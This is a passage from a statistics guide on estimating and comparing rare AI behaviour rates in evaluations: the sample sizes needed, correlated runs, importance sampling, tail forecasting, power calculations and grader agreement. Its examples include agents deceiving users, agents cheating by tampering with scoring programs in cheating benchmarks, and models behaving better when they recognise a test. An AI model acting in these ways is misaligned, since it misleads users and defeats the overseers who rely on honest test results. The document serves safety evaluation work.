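Suppose a model gives harmful replies to either 0.1% or 0.05% of prompts. (Kaur uses a factor of two because safety reports most commonly claim a 50% improvement.) The probability of seeing no harmful replies on 520 prompts is 0.999^520 = 59% at the higher rate and 0.9995^520 = 77% at the lower, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.59/0.77 = 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before seeing this result should lower their probability for the higher rate only slightly, from 50% to 44%.

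One harmful reply in 520 gives a ratio of 1.54, which raises the probability of the higher rate to 61%. This is still weak evidence, but it is stronger than the evidence from finding no harmful replies.

The clean result is much more informative for more common behaviours. The table shows the probability that the higher rate is correct after a clean result on 520 prompts, given a prior probability of 50% and an alternative rate half as high.

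| Higher rate | After no events | After one event |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.5% | 21% | 35% |
| 0.1% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% | 49% | 66% |
| 0.001% | 50% | 67% |

In the top two rows, even one harmful reply in 520 prompts suggests that the model's rate is below 1%, because a model with a rate of 1% would produce about five.

Suppose a researcher tests n prompts to compare two possible failure rates, p and p/2. A clean result multiplies the odds in favour of p by about e^(−np/2), and a single failure multiplies them by about 2e^(−np/2). These shifts are equal in size and opposite in direction when np = ln 2, which makes p about 0.69/n, or 0.13% for 520 prompts and 0.0007% for 100,000. Above that rate, a clean result shifts the odds more than a single failure does, and the reverse is true below it.

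Kaur also calculates how many clean prompts it takes to reduce the odds of the higher rate by a given factor:

| Reduction in the odds | Rate 1% | Rate 0.1% | Rate 0.01% | Rate 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| 10 times | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| 100 times | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

How far a test must reduce the odds that a model is unsafe depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, the model should be released only when the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1 to 100. If the odds start even, they must fall a hundredfold. For behaviours with rates below about 0.0014%, a test of 100,000 prompts, the practical ceiling, can't even halve the odds when the behaviour never appears. Kaur argues that developers should then rely on other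 kinds of evidence instead of larger tests.

These results depend heavily on the choice of a factor of two between the worrying and acceptable rates. If the acceptable rate is instead a tenth of the worrying one, and the worrying rate is 1%, reducing the odds of the worrying rate tenfold takes 255 clean prompts instead of 458. A single failure at a very low rate then multiplies those odds by almost ten, compared with at most two in the table. If others can reproduce the failure, it also proves that the model is capable of the behaviour, a possibility that no number of clean runs can rule out.

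### When the runs are not independent

The rule of three and Kaur's formulas both assume independent runs, but prompts written from the same template tend to give similar results.

Suppose 520 prompts come from about 21 families of 25, and the correlation within a family is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the effective sample size is 153. Using 153 in the formula for zero events raises the upper bound from 0.57% to 1.9%.

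Kaur warns that this shortcut is only approximate, because the design effect describes the variance of an estimate, not the probability of observing no cases. A *beta-binomial* model, which gives each family its own rate drawn from a Beta distribution, is more accurate and gives a bound of 1.2% in this example. If the language model responded the same way to every prompt in a family, the 520 prompts would give only as much information as 21 independent prompts, and the bound would be 13%.

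A study with no events can't show which of these bounds is right, because its results are all zeros whatever the correlation is. The researcher has to use a correlation estimated from a milder or more common version of the behaviour, or report the bound for several values of the correlation.

### What the grader and the prompts leave out

Kaur's results also hold only for a fixed scoring rule. If a grader detects half of all events, finding none in 520 prompts limits the rate of detected events to 0.57%, so the real rate could be as high as 1.15%. A more sensitive grader can therefore help as much as a larger sample, provided it doesn't raise more false alarms, which can outnumber the real events at such low rates. Counting borderline replies as events would raise the rate into a range that the test can measure, but the result would then describe a different and milder behaviour.

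If a tester adapts each message to the model's last reply, the whole campaign is one trial, however many messages it contains. It can still be strong evidence. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. The same reduction would take about 4,400 clean prompts at a rate of 0.1%. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of safe models, its failure reduces the odds by only a third. Testers have to learn these percentages by trying the campaign on models whose behaviour they already know. Even then, the campaign may work less well on a model that recognises the test and behaves better because of it.

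Finding no cases of a behaviour in a test also doesn't show how often it occurs with prompts unlike those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries, and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. This matters less if the claim is about deliberate attacks, which may well look like the test prompts.

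### Sampling where the behaviour is likely

Ordinary runs are an inefficient way to measure a rare behaviour because most of them don't show it. Suppose tools fail in 1% of an agent's tasks, and the agent deceives its user in 2% of those. Deception after a tool failure then occurs in 0.02% of all tasks, and a team would need about 15,000 ordinary runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the team runs only tasks with failing tools, it can expect 20 cases in 1,000 runs. Multiplying the observed share by 1% then gives the contribution of tool failures to the overall rate of deception. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling and then correcting in this way for failures too rare for their simulation.

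Oversampling can measure a known danger with fewer runs, but the result leaves out any deception in the other 99% of tasks. If the team also runs 1,000 of those tasks and finds no deception, it could still add as much as 0.3 percentage points to the overall rate, which is 15 times the part the team measured.

Several newer methods use a statistical model or an automated search to concentrate on the risky cases, but they estimate different quantities. For example, if one of 10,000 equally common prompts triggers a behaviour in half of its runs and the rest never do, the rate for that prompt is 50%, but the average over all prompts is 0.005%. The worst case in a deployment depends on the number of uses, since 100 random uses will almost certainly miss the bad prompt and 100,000 will almost certainly include it.

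### Forecasting the worst prompt in a large deployment

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the worst case from a much smaller sample of prompts. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw perhaps 1,000 prompts from the same source as the prompts in the deployment.
2. For each prompt, estimate the probability p that a reply shows the behaviour.
3. Take the ten prompts with the highest probabilities.
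4. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line between the scores and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
5. Extend the line to the share of interest, such as one prompt in 100,000.

The straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 typically has a probability of 0.01%, and the worst in 1,000 has 0.1%. Then −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, so the factor is 0.75. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 3.9, so the worst of 100,000 prompts should produce the behaviour in about 2% of replies, 20 times the rate for the worst of 1,000.

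The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima. The theory shows that the upper tails of many distributions approach one of a few standard shapes, and the method assumes the shape that gives a straight line here. The method also assumes that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how likely the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts was to elicit that information. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false reassurance.

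In most of these tests, p was the probability of one specific harmful text, which the researchers could calculate directly from the model's token probabilities. In a smaller test, they estimated p by sampling 100 to 500 replies per prompt. In 75% of cases in that smaller test, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's probability would exceed 50%. But sampling 100 replies to each of 1,000 prompts means generating 100,000 replies, which is affordable for short answers but usually far too expensive for agents.

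A deployment can also be risky without any especially bad prompt. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 0.001% chance of producing the behaviour, the chance of seeing it at least once is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this total risk too, but their forecasts are typically off by more than a factor of ten.

The forecasts have no confidence intervals, and they depend heavily on which ten prompts are the worst in the sample. The tests extrapolated by up to three orders of magnitude. Forecasting for billions of uses from 1,000 prompts would require extrapolating by about six, and users may change how they write prompts in the meantime.

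### Sampling from an altered model

A method called *importance sampling* can estimate the rate for a single prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use it to estimate how often models with safety training give harmful replies. One such model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave harmful replies to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful reply.

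Their method works as follows:

1. Alter the model's internal activations so that the behaviour becomes more common, and test several versions on a tenth of the prompts to find the one that should give the most precise estimates.
2. Sample replies from the altered model and have a grader mark the events.
3. Give each event a weight, which is the probability of that exact reply under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.
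4. Add up the weights of the events and divide by the total number of replies.

For example, suppose 100 of 500 replies from the altered model are events, and each was 2,000 times less likely under the original model. Each event then has a weight of 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.01%. If the 500 replies had come from the original model, there would have been a 95% chance of seeing no events.

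The estimate is right on average if the altered model can produce every harmful reply that the original can. But if a few replies have very large weights, the result depends almost entirely on whether the sample includes them. Researchers can limit this problem by blending the altered model with the original or by switching back to the original after the first part of a reply.

For most prompts, 1,000 weighted replies gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary ones. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs about 5% to 10% as many samples as plain counting. They also found that it needed fewer samples for flattery and made-up facts, especially where these were rare.

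The comparison can't confirm the smallest estimates, some of which are below one in a billion, because it left out every prompt that produced no events in 10,000 ordinary replies. The method would be most useful for those prompts.

The method requires access to the model's weights, and the tests used single replies from models that do not reason before answering. The method would be harder to apply to long agent runs, because each run is weighted by a product of ratios, one for every token the agent writes, and such products can vary enormously.

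A precise estimate for one prompt may also be far off for a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, and the probability of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings.

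They also used estimates for 30% of the reworded prompts to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. This was a fairly easy test, though, because a random split puts rewordings of the same requests in both groups.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, also estimate how often rare replies to a fixed prompt occur, but without altering the model. They cut a reply at some point, let the model rewrite the rest, and accept or reject the new version by a rule that favours unusual replies. They then reweight the results to correct for that preference. They tested the method on a small model that writes children's stories, with hard-to-read stories as the rare event.

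### Searching over prompts

Researchers can also use importance sampling to choose prompts when estimating an average over a whole distribution of them. Kim and colleagues did this with school mathematics problems whose names and numbers they could vary. The errors were highly concentrated. In one template, 82% of the model gpt-oss-20b's errors occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7.

One method starts by choosing all values equally often, then gradually favours those that have produced errors. If it ends up drawing the value 2/7 five times as often as it did at the start, each error on 2/7 counts as one fifth of an error. It always keeps some of the original random draws so that no kind of problem disappears from the sample.

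Kim and colleagues report that this method needed up to 156 times fewer samples than uniform sampling for an equally narrow interval. They got that figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, counting an error when the majority of 16 answers was wrong. When they took the majority of four answers on the same template, the reduction was only 1.06 times. Majority votes remove random mistakes and leave systematic ones, which are easier to target. Studies of misconduct usually count single runs, so the reduction would probably be smaller for them.

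Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only a model's replies, so their method works on commercial models too. They studied extremely long and repetitive replies, and reached the rare cases in stages:

1. Draw 1,000 prompts from a fixed random distribution and measure the length of each reply.
2. Find the length that the longest 10% of replies reach, and keep the prompts that produced them.
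3. Make random changes to those prompts to get 900 new ones, keeping a change only if the reply still reaches that length.
4. Repeat from step 2 until at least a tenth of the replies reach the target length.
5. Multiply the shares from all the stages.

For one Nvidia model, the longest 10% of replies had at least 637 tokens. Of the replies above that length, 10% had at least 1,267 tokens, and 93% of those reached the target of 20,000. The estimated share of replies that reach the target is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.93 = 0.93%, based on 2,800 replies.

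Plain counting would have found about 26 events in 2,800 replies at that rate, so the search was hardly necessary. The search is more useful for rarer events. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the estimated probability of a reply with at least 6,000 tokens was 0.023%, based on 3,700 replies. Plain counting over the same number of replies would have found less than one event on average.

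Eshra and colleagues compared four of their estimates with direct counts. Each estimate, averaged over five repetitions, fell within the 95% interval from the corresponding count. They make no claim about accuracy at much lower probabilities.

The method requires a score that rises gradually towards the event. Length works well for this, but an agent either lies or doesn't, so the method can be used for lying only if a grader can also score how close the agent came.

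The prompts are also artificial. A procedure generates them by turning random numbers into strings of tokens from a language model's vocabulary, and using a different model for this step changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. One model, Phi-4-reasoning, exceeded 20,000 tokens on every one of its first 200 prompts, which it would be very unlikely to do in normal use. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are meant for comparing models under the same conditions, not for estimating how common the behaviour is in deployment.

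### Choosing which error to risk

Methods for estimating very low probabilities can err in either direction. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested several methods on small models, estimating the probability that a model would choose a particular next word when that probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that search through prompts often found no cases and returned an estimate of zero. A method that recombines parts of the model's internal activations avoided this but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu developed a staged search within the activations, which was often the most accurate method when overestimates and underestimates were penalised equally. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, the method that tended to overestimate could do better.

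A safety team that would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a real danger may therefore prefer a method that tends to overestimate. It should first test the method on a behaviour common enough to count directly, because an interval calculated from the method's own samples doesn't account for kinds of failure that the search never found. This test is especially important for agents, because the published tests of these methods used single replies, multiple-choice answers or single words. Until there is better evidence, direct counting and oversampling of risky scenarios are safer for long agent runs, even though they can't estimate the lowest rates.

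## Comparing the rates of two models or two conditions

A developer may want to know whether a new model deceives its users less often than the old one, or a researcher may want to know whether an added instruction makes an agent more honest. Both questions are about the difference between two rates. Each rate has its own sampling error, so the difference is less certain than either rate, and establishing a small difference can take thousands of runs.

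### The error of a difference

Suppose a team runs two models 100 times each. The first misleads its user in 20 runs and the second in 30. An error in either estimate shifts the difference, so for independent runs the two variances add up:

standard error of the difference = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

The standard error of the difference is √(0.0016 + 0.0021) = 0.061, or 6.1 points, compared with 4.0 and 4.6 points for the separate rates. The difference is 10 points, with a 95% interval from about −2 to 22, so the second model could be far worse than the first or slightly better.

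If the two rates are similar, the variance of the difference is about twice that of a single rate. Getting the same margin of error therefore requires twice as many runs of each model, or four times as many in total. Measuring one rate near 50% to within 5 points requires 385 runs, while measuring the difference between two such rates with the same precision requires 769 runs of each model.

A team that compares every new version with the same old model can save runs by measuring the old model once with a large number of runs. The old model's sampling error then adds almost nothing to the uncertainty in each comparison. This only works if the old results still describe the same setup, which is doubtful if the grader, the tools or the hosted model has changed since.

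### Power

Researchers usually call a difference *statistically significant* if its 95% interval excludes zero. The *power* of a study is the probability that it finds a significant difference if a true difference of a stated size exists.

If the true rates are 20% and 30%, a study with 100 runs of each model has only about 38% power. The observed difference has to be at least 12 points to be significant, which is more than the true difference of 10 points. Studies that find a significant difference therefore overestimate it, reporting about 16 points on average.

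The usual target is 80% power. The number of runs needed of each model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ) / (p₁ − p₂)²

If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed difference would fall below the threshold by chance in half of all studies. If the true difference were 0.84 standard errors larger, this would happen in 20% of studies. For true rates of 20% and 30%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01, or 291 runs of each model.

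| True rates | Runs of each model for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 20% and 50% | 36 |
| 20% and 30% | 291 |
| 5% and 10% | 432 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,562 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,316 |
| 30% and 33% | 3,760 |

Kaur calculates that a study needs about 3,679 prompts for each of the two models to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%. This assumes a one-sided test, which can detect only a fall and so uses 1.645 instead of 1.96. A two-sided test needs 4,670 prompts per model. The one-sided test is reasonable if the researcher chose it in advance and would treat a rise the same way as no change.

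Kaur also simulated how often eight published test sets would detect this halving. The power ranged from 14.9% for the smallest set (250 prompts) to 59.3% for the largest (2,100 prompts). For the 520 prompts of AdvBench it was 22.6%, so a developer who had halved the rate would fail to show it more than three times out of four. Yet seeing no cases of the behaviour in the same 520 prompts would be more than enough to rule out a rate of 1%. A test set can therefore be large enough to put an upper limit on one model's rate but far too small to show that the next model is better.

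### Overlapping intervals do not show equality

Two models' rates can differ significantly even when their error bars overlap, so the overlap check that readers often use can mislead them. Suppose one model shows the behaviour in 40 of 200 runs and the other in 60 of 200. The textbook 95% intervals are 14.5% to 25.5% and 23.6% to 36.4%, which overlap. But the interval for the difference is 1.6 to 18.4 percentage points, which excludes zero, so the difference is significant.

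If the 95% intervals (estimate ± 1.96 standard errors) from two independent runs don't overlap, the difference is significant at the 5% level, but if they do overlap, it may or may not be. Two intervals of equal width stop overlapping only when the estimates are 3.92 standard errors apart, 1.96 for each interval. The difference is already significant at 2.77 standard errors, because independent errors partly cancel and the standard error of the difference is only √2 times that of each estimate.

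A non-significant difference doesn't show that two rates are equal either. In the example with 100 runs of each model, the interval includes both zero and 20 points. To claim that two rates are practically the same, a researcher has to say in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that the whole interval lies within that limit in either direction. For two rates near 25% and a limit of 5 points either way, this takes at least 577 runs of each model, even if the observed rates are identical.

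### Running both models on the same scenarios

When a study is meant to describe a wider set of scenarios, part of the error in each rate comes from the choice of scenarios. If the researcher tests both models on the same scenarios, an unusually provocative selection will probably raise both rates, and subtracting one rate from the other removes much of this shared error.

Suppose a team runs two models once each on the same 100 scenarios. The first misleads its user in 20 scenarios and the second in 30, as before, and the results line up like this:

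| | Second model misleads | Second model is honest |
|---|---|---|
| First model misleads | 15 | 5 |
| First model is honest | 15 | 65 |

The difference comes entirely from the 20 scenarios where the models behaved differently. Each scenario gets a score of 1 if only the second model misled its user, −1 if only the first did, and 0 otherwise. The average score is 0.10, and its standard error is √(20 − 10²/100)/100, or 4.4 points. The interval is now 1.5 to 18.5 points instead of −2 to 22, with the same number of runs and the same two rates.

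When each model is run several times per scenario, the researcher subtracts one model's rate of the behaviour from the other's in each scenario. The standard error of the mean difference is the standard deviation of these differences divided by the square root of the number of scenarios. A cluster bootstrap also works if it keeps both models' runs of a scenario together.

If only the two models' standard errors and the correlation between their scores are available, Miller gives an equivalent formula:

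paired standard error = √( SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × correlation )

As an example, Miller compares two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, on three real tests. Galleon wins by 2.5 points on the mathematics test MATH, but loses by 3.1 on the coding test HumanEval and by 2.7 on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in ten languages. A reader who only counts wins would prefer Dreadnought. On MATH, each model has a standard error of 0.7 points and the correlation between their question scores is 0.5, so the paired standard error is also 0.7 and the confidence interval for the difference is 1.2 to 3.8 points. Without pairing, it would be 0.6 to 4.4.

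The intervals for the other two tests include zero, so the only significant difference is the one in Galleon's favour. The MGSM interval, −6.1 to 0.7 points, includes zero because all translations of a problem are counted as one group. Treating the 2,500 questions as independent and ignoring the pairing would have given about −5.2 to −0.2, a significant difference in Dreadnought's favour.

A correlation of 0.5 between two equally variable scores halves the variance of their difference. A worked example in Miller's paper reduces the variance by only a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but the paper's own formula reduces it to 1/12. Because of this error, the example's sample size for detecting a difference of 3 points is 969 questions when it should be about 727.

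Pairing doesn't remove the randomness within scenarios, because one model's lucky run tells us nothing about the other's. Miller's planning formula keeps the two parts separate. In the notation of the scenario budget, with R runs of each model per scenario and within-scenario variances W₁ and W₂, the number of scenarios is

M = 7.85 × ( D + W₁/R + W₂/R ) / (difference)²

where D is the variance, across scenarios, of the true difference between the models. If both models have the same rate in the same scenarios, D is zero.

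The table applies this to rates of 20% and 30%, with an intraclass correlation of 0.5 for each model and a correlation of 0.8 between the models' true rates across scenarios.

| Design | Scenarios per model | Runs of each model |
|---|---|---|
| Different scenarios, one run each | 291 | 291 |
| Different scenarios, five runs each | 175 | 875 |
| Same scenarios, one run each | 176 | 176 |
| Same scenarios, five runs each | 60 | 300 |

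If the two models are tested on different scenarios, running each scenario five times instead of once triples the total number of runs and reduces the number of scenarios needed by only 116 per model. If they are tested on the same scenarios, five runs per scenario reduce the number needed by two thirds and less than double the total number of runs. This is because comparing models on the same scenarios removes the effect of the scenarios' shared difficulty, so most of the remaining error comes from the randomness of single runs, which repetition reduces. More runs per scenario are therefore often justified when comparing two rates than when estimating one.

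Pairing helps only if the same scenarios tend to provoke the behaviour in both models and the claim extends beyond the tested scenarios. Even then, it isn't enough to distinguish models that are nearly equal, like most adjacent models in the coding ranking by Zhou and colleagues.

### Small counts

Suppose one model shows a behaviour in none of 100 runs and another in five of 100. The textbook formula again gives a standard error of zero for the model with no events, so its interval for the difference, 0.7 to 9.3 points, looks significant but is unreliable.

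Fisher's exact test avoids this by calculating how likely each split of the five events would be if the two rates were equal. Each event would then be about equally likely to come from either model, so the chance that all five come from the same one is roughly 2 × 0.5⁵ = 6%. The exact figure, which accounts for the limited number of runs, is 5.9%, slightly above the usual 5% threshold for significance. With equal numbers of runs, six events against none is the smallest such difference that is significant, at 2.9%.

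For an interval, a good choice is a method that Robert Newcombe recommended in 1998, which combines the two models' Wilson intervals. With observed rates p̂₁ and p̂₂, Wilson limits l and u, and a difference of p̂₂ − p̂₁, its ends are

lower end = p̂₂ − p̂₁ − √( (p̂₂ − l₂)² + (u₁ − p̂₁)² )

upper end = p̂₂ − p̂₁ + √( (u₂ − p̂₂)² + (p̂₁ − l₁)² )

For none against five, this gives an interval of 0.3 to 11.2 percentage points, which just excludes zero, although the difference is not quite significant under Fisher's test. Fisher's test is cautious in the same way as the Clopper–Pearson interval, and the evidence is best read as borderline.

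Both methods assume independent runs. If instead both models ran once on each of the same scenarios, the researcher can take only the scenarios where they behaved differently and test whether these split evenly, as fair coin tosses would. In the example with 100 scenarios, the models differed in 20, and in 15 of those only the second model showed the behaviour. If the models are equal, a split at least that uneven has a probability of 4.1%. With fewer than six differing scenarios, the test cannot reach significance at the 5% level, even if all of them go the same way. With several runs per scenario, the researcher can apply the same test to the number of scenarios in which each model showed the behaviour in a higher share of runs.

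### How much a coding score varies between repetitions

Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 coding runs that show how large a difference can arise when nothing has changed. The runs cover twelve combinations of model, agent program and temperature, with ten passes through the 500 tasks for each combination.

Most papers report the score from a single pass through the tasks, but one model's scores ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% over ten passes, even at temperature zero.

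The best and worst of ten passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, but this gap overstates the typical error and tends to grow with the number of passes. The standard deviation between passes is a better measure, and ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At the median, two single passes of the same agent would differ by at least 2 points about 35% of the time and by at least 3 points about 16% of the time. Many papers report improvements of that size from one pass per agent.

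Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many passes of each agent give 80% power at the 5% level:

| True improvement | Standard deviation 0.7 | Standard deviation 1.5 | Standard deviation 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

At the median, detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 9 passes, or 4,500 runs of each agent, and detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 36 passes, or 18,000 runs of each. These figures assume that the researcher knows the standard deviation. A researcher who has to estimate it from nine passes needs about one more pass.

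Running the agent twice on the same tasks can give a rough estimate of the noise beforehand, because it shows how often the result on a task changes. If the tasks are independent, a standard deviation of 1.5 points in the rate from pass to pass means that two passes disagree on about 22% of the 500 tasks.

These figures cover only the noise on those 500 tasks. A claim about coding tasks in general must also account for the choice of tasks. If the true difference between two agents varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, the choice of 500 tasks adds a standard error of 0.9 points to the comparison. A 1-point gain could therefore be real on this benchmark but provide little evidence that the agent is better at coding in general.

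### Many behaviours or many models

Each additional comparison adds another chance of a false alarm, just as each additional look at the data does. If a team compares two identical models on 20 independent behaviours, testing each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Comparing many models has the same effect. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so if all had the same rate, about nine or ten pairs would differ significantly by chance.

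The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each needs a p-value below 0.25%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or lower, even if the behaviours are related, but it reduces power, so detecting a difference between rates of 20% and 30% takes 553 runs of each model instead of 291.

A team that only wants a list of behaviours to look into may accept a few false alarms. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* keeps their expected share of the list below a chosen level. For a level of 5%, the team sorts the p-values of all m tests from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its position times 0.05/m, and reports the difference with that p-value and all those before it. The procedure suits a first screening, after which the team can test the listed behaviours in new runs.

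A researcher who names one main comparison before seeing the data can test it at the full 5% level with 291 runs and present the other 19 comparisons as exploratory. Naming the comparison in advance also prevents researchers from trying several graders, definitions of the behaviour or subsets of scenarios and publishing the combination with the clearest result. This form of multiple testing is harder to spot because the paper may contain only one test. Kaur recommends that developers register the harm categories, the rates they want to be able to detect, the sampling plan and the decision criteria before any decision on deployment.

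Selection also biases the estimates. Of 20 models, the one with the lowest observed rate probably has a low true rate, but chance probably lowered its observed rate further. A fair estimate therefore requires new runs, as after a pilot.

### Gray Swan's cheating rates

The security company Gray Swan launched a public comparison of this kind, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks, one of which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. For each of 20 models, Gray Swan publishes the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

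*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. If each of the 25 scenarios had one variant, each model would have 125 runs, and one cheating run would be a rate of 0.8%. But rates such as 1.1% and 4.1% don't correspond to a whole number of runs out of 125, so some scenarios probably have several variants.

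Faisal also gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which has a rate of 4.1%. If this is a 95% interval, it is about as wide as 140 independent runs would give. That number is a rough guide for the other models. The table shows how many independent runs of each model would give 80% power if the published rates were true.

| Models | Rates | Independent runs of each |
|---|---|---|
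| Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.2 Astra | 62.8% and 0.8% | about 10 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen and GPT-6.2 Astra | 18.6% and 0.8% | about 40 |
| Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.0% and 0.8% | about 120 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 | 62.8% and 50.9% | about 270 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra | 4.1% and 0.8% | about 340 |
| Gemini 4 Neon and Claude Opus 5.5 | 8.0% and 4.1% | about 580 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.1% and 0.8% | about 16,400 |

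The design can easily detect the first two gaps, and perhaps the third, but the other four are too small. The threshold for a detectable gap may be too low for models with middling rates, because each run gives less information when an agent always cheats in some scenarios and never in others. Even if each scenario counted as a single observation, leaving only 25 per model, the gap between the top and bottom models would still be more than six standard errors.

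Astra's true rate could be as high as the 4.1% published for Opus 5.5, because one event in 125 independent runs (0.8%) has a Wilson interval of 0.1% to 4.4%. The difference looks significant only if this uncertainty is ignored and Astra's 0.8% is compared with the interval for Opus 5.5, which lies entirely above it. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are tied at 4.1%, but with independent errors of this size their true rates could easily differ by 4 points.

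All the models face the same scenarios, so a paired analysis might distinguish some models whose rates look too close to tell apart in the table. According to Faisal, Gray Swan publishes its data by model and environment, so outsiders can try this. There are 190 possible pairs, so they should choose the ones that matter before looking at the data.

None of these intervals account for the variation that would come from other people choosing different scenarios. CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, also measures how often agents take forbidden shortcuts. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports CheatBench rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, far above the upper end of the Gray Swan interval, and 78% for Grok. Claude does much better than Grok on both benchmarks, so that comparison seems fairly robust, but the rates clearly depend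 on the tasks.

Gray Swan wants the cheating rate to be "very close to 0%" because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day (TechRadar, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*). If developers get close to that target, the gaps between leading models will shrink to fractions of a percentage point, and a benchmark with 25 scenarios and five repetitions will no longer be able to rank them.

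## Measuring agreement and giving it a confidence interval

Every behavioural rate depends on a grader's decisions about which runs show the behaviour. Researchers usually check the grader by having a second one label some of the same transcripts (records of what the agent did) and reporting how often the two agree. That figure is also an estimate from a sample. It can be far less certain than it looks when the behaviour is rare, because the most common measure of agreement depends almost entirely on the few transcripts that at least one grader flagged.

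### Graders, runs and statements

Papers use the word "agreement" for three different comparisons:

- *Two graders read the same transcript.* If they disagree, the definition of the behaviour is unclear or at least one of them made a mistake.
- *The agent runs the same scenario twice.* If the outcomes differ, the agent's behaviour varies, even if the grader never errs.
- *The agent states what it would do, and a researcher then runs the scenario.* If statement and action differ, the statement may be wrong, or the behaviour may simply vary from run to run.

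A language model grader can also be consistent but wrong. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, score the same answers five times each. Agreement among the five scores was 0.91, where 1 is perfect, but their average had a correlation of only 0.67 with human scores. Removing the reference answer and the scoring criteria from the prompt hardly changed the agreement (0.90) but lowered the correlation to 0.49.

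Mixing the comparisons can therefore make a grader appear to agree with people more than it does. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) calculates agreement among four raters: one person and three passes by the same model. Three of the six pairs compare the model with itself. If the passes agreed with each other 98% of the time and with the person 80% of the time, the average over all pairs would be 89%. The paper also compares the person with each pass separately, which avoids the problem.

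### One table, four measures

Two graders independently read 100 transcripts, each from a different scenario, and decide whether the agent misled its user:

| | Second grader: yes | Second grader: no |
|---|---|---|
| First grader: yes | 8 | 4 |
| First grader: no | 6 | 82 |

*Percentage agreement* is the share of transcripts with matching labels, here 90%. It is easy to understand, but when a behaviour is rare, it tends to be high even if the graders' labels are unrelated. The first grader says yes to 12% of the transcripts and the second to 14%. If their labels were independent, both would say yes to 0.12 × 0.14 = 1.7% of transcripts and no to 0.88 × 0.86 = 75.7%, so they would agree on 77.4%.

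*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. With a for the observed agreement and e for the agreement expected from unrelated labels,

κ = (a − e) / (1 − e) = (0.900 − 0.774) / (1 − 0.774) = 0.56

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the level expected by chance, and negative when agreement is below that level. It works well when two graders each put every transcript into one of a few categories.

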